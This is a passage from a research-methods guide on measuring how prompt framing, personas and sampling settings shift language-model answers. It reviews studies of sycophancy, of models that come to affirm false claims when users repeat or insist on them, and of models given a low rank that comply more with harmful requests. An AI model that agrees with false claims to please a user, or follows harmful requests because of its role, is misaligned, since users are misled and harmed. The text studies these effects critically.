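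To check that the effects did not depend on one wording, they rewrote three of the cues in two ways each and reran them on a subset of the items. The table gives the change in sycophantic answers from the neutral prompt, in percentage points, with the average for the two rewordings in brackets:

| Cue | Unsupported statements | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for reassurance | +22.4 (+19.8) | +15.3 (+14.2) |
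| The user is distressed | −0.8 (+1.4) | +5.2 (+6.1) |
| The user asks for an independent judgment | −19.6 (−18.2) | −4.2 (−2.9) |

Asking for reassurance greatly increased agreement, and the effect held when the wording changed. The shift looks like an error, since a request for reassurance is no evidence that the user is right. But asking for reassurance "that I am right about this" also reveals that the user holds the belief, whereas the neutral prompt presents the statement without saying whose it is. Some of the rise may come from that information. Consistent with this explanation, agreement in several models was also high when the user said only "I may be wrong, but I think this statement is true". This hedged prompt would be a better baseline for measuring the effect of asking for reassurance.

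*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) separates the user's influence from the claim's more cleanly. It presents two rival factual claims, in neutral wording, as a bet between the user and a friend, and uses flipped versions of the claims to control for order. Since both claims have a supporter, a model that favours the user's side whichever claim the user backs must be responding to who holds the claim.

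Huang and colleagues also give each item a sensitivity score, which is the share of pairs of framings that produced different verdicts. Eight framings make 28 pairs. If s of the eight answers are sycophantic, the score is:

s × (8 − s) / 28

If one answer differs from the rest, the score is 7 / 28 = 0.25, and an even split gives the maximum, 16 / 28 = 0.57. On the unsupported statements, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.234, close to one differing answer per item. The score doesn't show the direction of the changes, as Huang and colleagues point out. It also needs a noise baseline if the researcher samples the answers, because a model that agrees at random 10 per cent of the time, whatever the framing, would average 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18.

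Framing can also change the rest of an answer without changing the verdict, so an experiment that records only verdicts can miss the effect. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, every model rejected all eleven myths whether or not the user posed as a convinced believer, but the answers to the believer were more complex and harder to read.

### Framing in mental health conversations

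People can disagree about whether a frame adds information. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) tested seven open models, each with at most 9 billion parameters, on 653 descriptions of mild, ambiguous distress. Each description had six versions, including a baseline. The study measured whether the answers stayed supportive and restrained or read more into the user's state than the user had said.

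In June 2026 they reported a logistic regression, a model of the log-odds of the second kind of answer. Raising e to the power of each coefficient gives an odds ratio relative to the baseline:

| Frame | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical documentation | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| Seeking an explanation | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| Seeking psychologically informed guidance | 1.02 | 2.8 |
| Worry about consequences | 0.78 | 2.2 |
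| Mental health support setting | 0.03 | 1.0 |

An odds ratio of 6.1 would, for instance, raise the answer's share from 35 per cent to about 77 per cent, so it does not make the answer six times as common.

It is doubtful that the six versions are as semantically similar as Bedoui and colleagues assume, or that the shifts show instability. The baseline user feels "emotionally unsettled" and doesn't know what to make of it. In the second frame, the user is trying to understand why, which invites interpretation. In the fourth, the user fears an effect on relationships or daily life, which is a new symptom of concern. The documentation frame turns the message into a note about a patient, so the model may take the writer for a clinician. A good human adviser would probably answer these differently too. The results show that the models respond to context, but showing that they respond wrongly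 would require frames that people judge equivalent.

The sizes of the shifts are also uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. In the main text, the share of interpretive answers under the documentation frame is 0.63 for Gemma 9B and 0.46 for Qwen 0.5B, but in the appendix it is 0.96 for both. The appendix baselines are 0.35 and 0.54, so the main text's figures may be increases over the baseline, though they don't match exactly. One sentence also describes the documentation frame's rates as the lowest, which contradicts the regression table.

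### Repeating a false claim

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested the effect of repetition alone in a paper in *Scientific Reports*. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that the team wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and put each to seven models 50 times in one conversation. GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3 per cent of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08 per cent, or four of 5,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 3.1 per cent, and the other four models stayed below 1.5 per cent.

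GPT-3.5 affirmed three of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth, a change that the average does not show. In some conversations it rejected a statement, later accepted it, and then alternated. The user offered no new argument, so these shifts were not a reasonable response to evidence. But each answer becomes part of the next prompt, so after the model agrees once, it is continuing a text that contains its own agreement. The 5,000 answers are also far from independent, because they come from only 100 conversations. A researcher could separate the effect of repetition from that of conversation length by placing 49 neutral exchanges before a single false claim.

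A second experiment used 33 increasingly forceful prompts, ending in insults. DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods most often, in 22.2 per cent of its answers, but ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) notes that many of these were sarcastic and that the annotators agreed least about this model. A sarcastic "of course, cheese is green" can easily be counted as agreement. All seven models are old by late-2026 standards, so the rates are out of date, but the drift within a conversation is still a good reason to test more than the first answer.

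### Explicit moral instructions

A prompt can also state which considerations should decide the question. This differs from redescribing the question or applying pressure, and the user usually wants the answer to shift.

In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) compared people's choices with those of GPT models in trolley dilemmas. In the classic case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A utilitarian would divert it because fewer people would die, while a deontologist would ask whether doing so breaks a duty, such as the duty not to kill. The models' choices differed markedly from people's, so the researchers tried telling the models which kind of reasoning to use.

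*Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) reprints the abstract of the 2026 journal version, which covers seven models. GPT-3.5 responded to the instructions but often refused to decide. GPT-4 gave utilitarian answers and essentially ignored the instruction to decide on deontological grounds. The later o3-mini followed that instruction faithfully but did not balance the utilitarian and deontological approaches when told to. Among models from other companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo kept a strong utilitarian bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human answers.

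These results show why a small shift is ambiguous. A model whose answers are already utilitarian can hardly become more so when told to be utilitarian, so only the opposite instruction tests whether instructions affect its answers. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) uses a fuller design, with 27 trolley scenarios in each of ten ethical framings, including a default one without moral guidance. Researchers can then compare the model's answers under each instruction with its default answers.

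Refusals complicate the comparison further. Suppose that without an instruction, a model diverts the trolley in 60 of 100 completions and never refuses to answer. With the instruction, it diverts the trolley in 30 of 100 and refuses in 50. If refusals are excluded, the share is 60 per cent both times, so the instruction appears to have had no effect, even though it made the model refuse half the time. Refusal should therefore be a separate category of answer.

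### Whether the classic biases have faded

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave language models trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Among earlier GPT models, larger ones chose the tempting answer more often, but the ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly. Memorised answers and visible reasoning are unlikely to fully explain this, because the problems were newly written and the models remained accurate even when the researchers kept them from working through the problem first. The models could still have been familiar with the type of problem.

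Unlike a trick question, the disease problem has no correct answer, so we can infer little about it from progress on trick questions. More recent evidence suggests that this difference matters. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if the trend in newer models left a fifth or less of the original effect. Of the 50, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings were failures of ability, while most of the surviving ones concerned preferences and judgment. For example, models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, but their tendency to adjust praise to the user's preference had strengthened.

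This seems to conflict with IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026), an account of research backed by UNESCO and University College London. Both results may hold, since "eventually" is a weaker standard. If each challenge had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a single challenge would rarely work, but at least one of 20 would succeed 64 per cent of the time.

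Besides better reasoning and familiarity, a stronger initial preference for the true answer could make a bias fade. De Marez and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning reduced the share of answers that flipped under pressure from 23.3 to 16.3 per cent on the same questions, mainly because the tuned models started with a larger margin in favour of the true answer. The researchers could not detect a change in how far pressure moved these margins relative to their spread within each model. A newer model may therefore resist false claims about facts it has learned well, but still accept them on questions where its margin is small.

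To separate the effects of reasoning and familiarity, a researcher can give a model both the famous text and a new problem with the same structure, and in each case compare an immediate answer with one that follows a reasoning trace. The bias should return with the new problem if familiarity removed it, and in immediate answers if reasoning did. Familiarity can also create a bias, as it may have done with GPT-3's framing effect. Reasoning does not always make choices less human, since in Foster's game it brought Nemotron's choices much closer to people's.

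## Assigning a persona or a role

The persona in a prompt can be a full biography, a personality trait, a job or a place in a hierarchy. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports that models assigned a lower rank are more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### How a persona enters the prompt

The most direct place for a persona is the system prompt, which applies to the whole conversation. If a product doesn't let researchers change that prompt, they can put the persona in the user's message. The persona may be a role named in a few words or a biography. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) told models to respond "in a way that matches this description" and added everyday facts, such as a job in an animal shelter and a liking for mushroom ravioli.

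A persona can also build up through the conversation history. If a user has addressed the model as a patient for ten messages and the model has answered as one, its next answer continues a text in which it is already a patient, even without an instruction to play one. These methods could have different effects, so a researcher should use the same one in every condition.

A run without a persona is a useful baseline, but it still tests a character, because developers train their models to answer as a helpful assistant. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that modern models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood. The training also makes the answers more coherent. When Serapio-García and colleagues gave models two questionnaires about the same traits, the average correlation between the scores was about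 0.8 for the assistant version of Llama 2 70B and 0.00 for the version without assistant training.

### Controls for a persona experiment

An invented experiment on whether a cautious persona makes a model refuse more gambles shows what each control adds:

| Condition | Gambles refused |
|---|---|
| No persona | 40% |
| Irrelevant persona | 48% |
| Cautious persona, first text | 66% |
| Cautious persona, second text | 58% |

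The two cautious texts average 62 per cent, 22 points above the run without a persona. An irrelevant persona also adds 8 points, so only 14 of the 22 can be attributed to caution. A researcher who had used only the first cautious text would have estimated the effect of caution at 18 points.

The no-persona condition needs repeated runs, as the persona conditions do. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* measured each model's baseline traits with a 44-item questionnaire, repeated 20 times.

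The irrelevant persona serves as a placebo. Even a hobby may suggest a temperament, so using many such personas is safer than using one. Serapio-García and colleagues used 50, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes" and "My favorite holiday is Halloween".

The researcher should also check that the persona lasts, for example by asking about it at the start and end of the conversation and leaving those questions and answers out of the later prompts. The check should not measure the outcome a second time, so the researcher could ask the cautious character whether it buys travel insurance, but not whether it likes gambling. If the model has dropped the persona by the end, the later answers belong to a different condition from the earlier ones.

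### Setting a personality trait by prompt

Serapio-García and colleagues tested how precisely a prompt can set a trait. Their paper appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They used the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. The procedure had four steps:

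1. Collect 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion.
2. Add qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to create nine levels of each trait.
3. Combine the 5 × 9 = 45 profiles with the 50 biographies, which gives 2,250 prompts.
4. Present a 300-item personality questionnaire with each prompt, one item at a time, and record which answer from 1 to 5 the model considers most probable.

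This procedure produced 675,000 answers per model. In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the rank correlation between the requested level and the score averaged at least 0.80, where 1 would mean that every higher level gave a higher score.

The size of the shift varied more. The researchers compared the median scores at the lowest and highest levels, which could differ by at most 4 points. The average difference was 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest model, and 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Traits that the prompt did not mention stayed fairly stable, though conscientiousness and neuroticism moved somewhat.

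Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. When the prompt set only agreeableness, the agreeableness score of the small Flan-PaLM 8B rose from 2.37 at the lowest level to 4.12 at the highest. When the prompt also set the other four traits, it rose only from 2.88 to 3.52. With all five traits set, the scores of Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still shifted by at least 2.5 points on average for each trait.

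A shift in questionnaire scores is weak evidence by itself, because the prompt nearly states the answers. A model told that it is extremely talkative is likely to agree that it is the life of the party. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore had four of the models write social media posts under the same 2,250 descriptions, and used separate software to rate the personality in the text. The rank correlation between the requested level of a trait and its rating averaged 0.68 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.82 for GPT-4o, with the other two models in between. The lowest correlation was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B. That model often wrote "happy" and "relaxing" at the lowest level of neuroticism, and "hate" and "depressed" at the highest.

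The questionnaire scores also had an average correlation of 0.67 with the ratings of the posts, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. This doesn't mean that questionnaires reveal more about models than about people. The prompts pushed each trait to both extremes, and a wider range of a trait raises the correlation. If a text rating equals the trait plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the trait has a standard deviation of s, the correlation is:

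s / √(s² + 1)

This is 0.37 when s is 0.4 and 0.67 when s is 0.9. A wider range could therefore explain the whole difference, even if the posts were an equally noisy guide to personality in both cases. The prompt also set both the scores and the posts, so their agreement shows that the persona carried over from one task to the other. It does not show whether a model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour without a persona.

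The posts also changed in ways that the prompt had not requested. For example, a persona with extremely low openness expressed conservative political views. A researcher who compared high and low openness on a question about taxes might therefore be measuring the effect of those political views. Similarly, in Gui and Toubia's shopping simulation, a higher price also changed the customer's unstated characteristics.

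All these models date from 2024 or earlier. This part of the study also used only one wording for the questionnaire's instructions and answer scale, though it varied the biographies. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* found that scores still change with question order and phrasing, so the nine levels might look less orderly if the questionnaire varied more.

### Treatment effects with and without personas

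Researchers who simulate human participants usually give each one a different persona. In an early large test, *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) reran 45 marketing studies with 19,447 personas created with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The personas reproduced 76 per cent of the 111 main effects and 68 per cent of all 133 findings. The overall rate was lower because only six or seven, calculated from these percentages, of the 22 interactions replicated. An interaction is a finding that one factor changes the effect of another.

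A replication rate doesn't show what the personas contributed, because the same model might have reproduced the effects without them. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, made that comparison in November 2026. They ran GPT-4o on three foreign-policy tasks that an earlier study had given to people:

- a choice of response to an epidemic, described in lives saved or lives lost
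- a judgment of whether a harmful military incident was deliberate, with or without deaths
- a rating of a proposal that came from an adversary or from another source

The prompt contained only the task in one condition, and in the other it also included a real respondent's survey answers, set out as an interview, and a short summary of that person's outlook. Zhu and colleagues classed each treatment effect as positive or negative if its 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero, and as unclear otherwise. For people, the first two effects were positive and the third was unclear. GPT-4o matched all three results when given personas. Without them, it matched the first two, but the third effect was positive.

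That is a difference of one task, and it depends on how the researchers wrote the persona. A persona with the survey answers but no summary matched only one of the three human results, fewer than with no persona. One with the survey answers and an instruction to reason step by step matched two. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the version with the summary partly because it did best on these same tasks, so a fair test of it would need new ones.

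### Personas and the spread of answers

Personas had a clearer effect on how much the answers varied. In the table below, the spread gap is the difference in spread between GPT-4o's answers and people's. The distance is how far, on average, the model's answers would have to move to match the whole human distribution. For both measures, lower values are closer to people.

| Task | Spread gap without personas | Spread gap with personas | Distance without personas | Distance with personas |
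|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 0.274 | 0.037 | 0.256 | 0.102 |
| Military incident | 0.086 | 0.020 | 0.078 | 0.178 |
| Proposal | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.249 | 0.291 |

For the military incident, personas brought the spread of answers closer to the human spread but moved the distribution as a whole further from the human one. This can happen when answers vary by the right amount around the wrong value. For example, if half of people answer 0.2 and half answer 0.4, while half of the model's answers are 0.6 and half are 0.8, the spreads are identical but the distributions are 0.4 apart.

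The added variation also did not show which people respond most to a treatment. Zhu and colleagues tested 108 combinations of a task and a personal characteristic. The model's result matched the human one in 91, all cases where neither people nor the model showed a clear effect. Six other combinations had a clear effect only in people and 11 only in the model, so the model reproduced none of the clear differences found in people.

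Personas can also produce too much variation. When GPT-4o agents with personas discussed the tasks in groups under a leader, the variance of the members' final answers was higher than in human groups on the epidemic (0.178 compared with 0.142) but lower on the proposal (0.012 compared with 0.042).

A researcher studying the model itself needs to know where the variation in its answers comes from. With a single fixed prompt, all of it comes from repeated sampling, but personas also change the prompt. The pooled answers can then split evenly even if the model gives the same answer every time it is given a particular persona, as in Foster's game, so the researcher has to run each persona several times.

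### Chatbots as therapy clients

In the studies above, the researchers wrote the character. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) assigned ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini only the role of psychotherapy client and let the models supply the life story. Claude repeatedly declined the role. The researchers asked the models questions from a list for therapists. Gemini compared its early training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once" and described a later stage as an adolescence with strict parents, though no prompt had suggested such a story.

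In January, The Week's *Can AI feel distress?* (2026) reported that the results had sparked debate. In September, Dolan's *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch* (2026) highlighted the risk for people who use chatbots for mental health support.

One of the two main readings is that the models have learned a stable way of describing themselves, which therapy questions bring out. The other is that they are playing the role of a therapy client, since clients in therapy stories usually have a painful past and training is the only past a chatbot has. Khadangi and colleagues favour the first reading but do not claim that the models suffer. A July 2026 version of their paper adds 525 controlled sessions, in which they counted themes such as training, constraint, shame and fear of replacement.

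One experiment varied the interviewer's manner but kept the questions the same, with 25 sessions for each manner. Every session ended with the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety.

| Interviewer | Average anxiety score | Emotional themes per answer | Technical themes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 13.1 | 1.78 | 1.99 |
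| Cognitive therapist | 14.0 | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Declines emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0.27 | 2.74 |

The distress almost disappeared with a neutral interviewer, which fits the interpretation that it was part of a role. The technical themes persisted, and Khadangi and colleagues treat this as evidence of a stable pattern. But language models do undergo training and have constraints, so any accurate self-description would mention them, and the persistence of these themes is not evidence of a lasting inner conflict.

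Other controls leave the same ambiguity:

- **A fresh conversation for each question.** This hardly changed the overall number of themes. The difference was 0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.41. The story therefore didn't need a long conversation to build up, although the number of themes did rise over the course of continuous sessions. But each fresh conversation still asked for a therapy client's story or an autobiography, so the role was present from the start.
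- **Answers in the third person.** Shame disappeared from all 175 answers, while explicit mentions of training remained in 60 per cent. The instruction also banned emotional language, so the first result may only show that the models obeyed it.
- **A performance review instead of therapy.** The themes were at least as common as in therapy, but a review asks about evaluation and limitations, which are among the themes.
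- **A direct correction.** Telling the models that their account was wrong did not detectably reduce the themes. The correction itself mentioned training and punishment, however, and Khadangi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept those ideas in play.

The researchers also compared the first answers in continuous and fresh sessions and found an average of 2.33 themes in both. This result adds little, because no conversation precedes the first answer in either condition.

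Khadangi and colleagues judge nine of their ten tests consistent with a stable pattern. But their version of that hypothesis allows the setting to determine how the pattern is expressed, so it fits both the appearance of distress and its absence. A better test would use conditions for which the two readings predict different results:

| Control | Expected if the self-description is stable | Expected if the model completes a role |
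|---|---|---|
| The client is a fictional AI with a different, invented training history | The model's usual themes intrude | The troubles follow the invented history |
| The same questions come up at a celebration of the model's success | Shame and fear remain | Pride and gratitude replace them |
| A different model plays this one in therapy | The account differs | The account is much the same |

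Khadangi and colleagues themselves propose assigning other identities and using a correction that avoids the words they are counting. The third control would help explain why the theme profiles of the three model families were so similar, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.97, where 1 means the same proportions. The similarity could come from a common stock of therapy stories or from the facts that the models share about how companies train them.

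The researchers also checked how far the role spreads by making 800 unrelated requests during the sessions, such as for recipes. The models fully complied with 86 per cent of them, but the share of sessions in which a theme appeared in at least one of these answers ranged from zero to 61 per cent, depending on the model and the experiment. An experimenter who runs a second task in the same conversation may therefore still be testing the model in its role as client.

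### Steerability and default behaviour

A persona shift measures a model's steerability, or how far a given text can move its answers. Serapio-García similarly says in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that models can reliably change how they mimic personality depending on the user.

A model's steerability does not determine its default behavior. Two models could be equally steerable, with agreeableness scores that both rise from 1.5 to 4.8 when the prompt changes from extremely low to extremely high. Without a persona, one might score 4.6 and the other 3.0, a difference most users would notice. Similarly, the anxiety scores of 13.1 and 0.04 from the therapy study describe how the models answered two kinds of interviewer. Neither score is the models' real level of anxiety, and their average would not correspond to any tested condition.

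A researcher interested in default behaviour should run the model without an added persona, under the system prompt its users get, and vary the wording of the questions. The persona conditions then show how far users or developers could move the model from that default. A small shift is harder to interpret, because a different persona prompt might produce a larger one. For example, Claude refused the role of therapy client as the researchers presented it, but it might still agree to write the same client's diary for a novelist.

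## Choosing sampling settings and recording the answers

Sampling settings determine how the software turns a model's probabilities into text. These settings and the rules for sorting answers into categories can both change the size of a measured shift, even when the prompts stay the same.

### Temperature and truncation

A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit. The software divides the logits z by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

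p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + …]

At temperature 1, these are the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose three options have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the first row of the table. At temperature 2 the power is ½, so the calculation uses square roots.

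| Temperature | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Temperature affects the size of the shift between conditions as well as the share of each answer. In the earlier invented example, a manipulation raised the share of yes answers from 60 to 75 per cent. If the answer is a single token and those are the shares at temperature 1, the same manipulation raises the share from 69 to 90 per cent (21 points) at temperature 0.5 and from 55 to 63 per cent (8 points) at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the answer is yes every time in both conditions, so the shift disappears. In log-odds, the shift at temperature T is the shift at temperature 1 divided by T. Two studies that used different temperatures can therefore report different effects of the same manipulation on the same model.

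Temperature 1 is a sensible default for studying a model, since it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A researcher who wants to know what users of a product see should use that product's temperature.

Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities. With the three options above, a top-k of 2 and a top-p of 0.9 both remove the third option and raise the probabilities of the others to 0.67 and 0.33.

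Truncation can also turn a gradual change in the model's probabilities into a sudden jump in how often an answer appears. With top-p at 0.9, the least likely of three options never appears while its probability is below 10 per cent. If a manipulation raises that probability from 9 to 12 per cent, the option's share of the completions goes from zero to 12 per cent. Researchers looking for rare answers can avoid this by setting top-p to 1 and switching top-k off, where the interface allows it.

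### Why a lower temperature does not simply sharpen whole answers

The table above describes a single token, but most answers are longer, and the software applies the temperature to each token separately. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) compare this with raising the probability of each whole answer to a power and then rescaling. They wanted to improve models' reasoning without further training, but the difference also matters for experiments.

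Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it would accept a gamble. The model answers "No" 40 per cent of the time and begins its answer with "I" the other 60 per cent. After "I", the next word is "would" 60 per cent of the time and "wouldn't" 40 per cent.

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5, token by token | Whole answers squared and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would | 36% | 48% | 37% |
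| I wouldn't | 24% | 21% | 17% |
| No | 40% | 31% | 46% |

"No" is the most likely answer at temperature 1. Sharpening the distribution over whole answers makes it more common, but lowering the temperature makes it less common, because temperature acts on each word separately and "I" is more likely than "No" as the first word. The share of answers that decline the gamble falls from 64 per cent at temperature 1 to 52 per cent at the lower temperature. At temperature 0 the software picks "I" and then "would", so the model accepts the gamble every time.

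Ji and colleagues prove that, to sharpen whole answers, the software would have to raise each token's probability to a power and then multiply it by a factor that depends on everything that could follow. In the example, this factor is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for "I" and 1 for "No", because nothing follows it. Ordinary low-temperature sampling leaves this factor out, so it favours a token that is likely now even if the text after it could go several ways. The two procedures agree on the last token of an answer, and therefore on any one-token answer.

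A model may produce thousands of reasoning tokens before its answer. The simple rule for log-odds then no longer holds, so researchers can't calculate the share of each answer at one temperature from the results at another and must run the experiment at both.

### What temperature 0 does not guarantee

Temperature 0 may give neither the most likely text nor the most common meaning, as the gamble shows, though researchers often choose it to get the model's typical answer. It can also cause problems in reasoning models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compared the length of models' traces with the time people spent on the same 160 puzzles about short stories. At temperature 0, some puzzles sent the models into repetitive loops that produced very long traces. Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for such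 models.

Holding puzzle length constant, Arthur found a correlation between trace length and human response time of 0.41 for one run of the open model GPT-OSS-20B at temperature 0, and 0.55 for the average of 25 runs at temperature 1. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.32 with 25 runs at temperature 0.6. These comparisons change both the temperature and the number of runs, and averaging alone would strengthen a correlation by reducing noise, which Arthur thinks is the likely explanation. Temperature does seem to matter when it is very high, since 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B at temperature 2 gave a correlation of only 0.22.

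The other reason for choosing temperature 0 is repeatability, but rounding can make runs differ even at that setting. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In arithmetic with three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, because each step rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. Providers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. The logits then differ slightly from run to run. This has no effect when one token is far ahead, but when two are nearly tied it can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. A long trace contains many near-ties. These rounding differences are one likely reason Bjarnason and colleagues got different scores from identical runs at temperature 0.

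Some interfaces accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but answers can still vary because of rounding differences in the computation or because the provider replaces the model behind a name. Model names that include a date, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", usually refer to one fixed version, while names without a date may not. Researchers who run an open model on their own hardware can fix the weights, the software and the batch size, and get close to exact repetition. With a commercial model, a repeatable distribution of answers is a more realistic goal, and rerunning the control condition at the end of the study shows whether that distribution has changed.

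### When an interface withholds a setting

Researchers have less control over commercial models than these formulas suggest. Some interfaces to reasoning models fix the temperature at its default, and an interface may also accept a value without applying it. The rules differ between models from the same company and change with new releases, so researchers should check the documentation for the exact model on the day they start. They should then test the setting, for example by asking a question that gets varied answers a few hundred times at the lowest permitted temperature and again at the highest. If the two distributions of answers are the same, the setting probably has no effect.

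Token probabilities are harder to get. Hu and Levy (2023) report in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that OpenAI removed access to the probabilities of arbitrary tokens in one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (October 2026) noted that most providers return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* that even those are unavailable for most leading reasoning models.

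If a model has no temperature setting, a researcher can sample repeatedly at the default and compare conditions within that model. Comparisons between models are weaker because their defaults may differ. To make claims about the effect of temperature, the researcher needs a model that allows it to be changed, usually an open one. Rewording the prompt to get more varied answers is no substitute, because it mixes differences between wordings with differences between runs.

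### Reasoning as a setting

When a model reasons first, the response distribution is an average over all the traces it could generate:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over traces of P(trace | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, trace)

Suppose 70 per cent of traces lead to yes with a probability of 0.95 and the other 30 per cent lead to yes with a probability of 0.05. The overall probability of yes is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. A researcher who read the token probabilities after a single trace would find 0.95 or 0.05, not 0.68. There are far too many possible traces to sum over, so the only practical way to estimate the overall probability is to generate many complete answers, each with its own trace.

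In September 2026, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues measured in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* how the answer distribution changes as a trace unfolds. They tested 16 open models on four sets of school mathematics and science questions. For each question they generated one trace, stopped at every sixteenth token, and had the model complete the text 16 times from that point. The share of completions ending in each answer estimates how likely the model was to give that answer from there. In their illustration, 12 is the most common answer at first, then becomes less common as 18 becomes more common. An experiment needs the response distribution at the start of the trace, because it averages over everything the model might go on to write. Later distributions apply only to that one trace.

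Among models with similar accuracy, some ranked the right answer first throughout, while others did so only late, or did so early and then switched to a wrong answer. Higher temperatures kept more answers as candidates and delayed the point at which one stayed above 80 per cent. Instruction tuning had the opposite effect.

Some of the movement must be chance, though. With 16 completions at each point, an answer with a true share of 40 per cent will beat one with 60 per cent about one time in seven, which would count as a change of leader. The paper reports that most of the variation in these measures lay between traces of the same model on the same task. Each question had only one trace, so that variation mixes differences between questions with differences between traces of the same question. The models were fairly old and the traces stopped at 600 tokens, so the results may not apply to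 the much longer traces of current models.

Many interfaces let the user choose how much a model reasons. In February 2026, Kamath and colleagues tested whether changing this setting or the temperature would bring models' answers closer to people's. They took 105 random items from an existing test of commonsense reasoning and split each into two pairs of a situation and a possible effect, such as a drought and the loss of the crops, which gave 210 pairs. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each effect was, from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models did the same 30 times per pair. The models agreed with people about very likely and very unlikely effects, but they seldom gave ratings near the middle, and their ratings of a given pair almost always varied less than people's.

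The researchers then varied the settings on 30 of the pairs. Higher temperatures produced more varied ratings, but many replies turned into endless strings of random tokens before the variation reached the human level. No model's median rating for any pair differed significantly between low and high reasoning effort. Across up to 240 comparisons, a test with a 5 per cent error rate would be expected to give about a dozen significant results by chance, so their test was probably too strict to detect small effects. The result also provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning compared with no reasoning, which was large for Nemotron's choices in Foster's game.

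A condition labelled "reasoning" may contain very little of it. Kamath and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.6, which typically gave the same rating in all 30 runs. At low and medium effort, every reply was exactly ten tokens long, including any hidden reasoning, which left no room for a reasoning trace. Even at high effort, only about a fifth of replies came with a summary of the reasoning. The researchers suspect that the system classed most of the questions as too easy to need reasoning. Anyone comparing reasoning with immediate answers should therefore record the number of tokens in each reply.

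### Three ways to obtain a distribution

A researcher can read the distribution of a model's answers from token probabilities, estimate it by sampling, or ask the model to state it, but these methods measure different things.

| Method | What it measures | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
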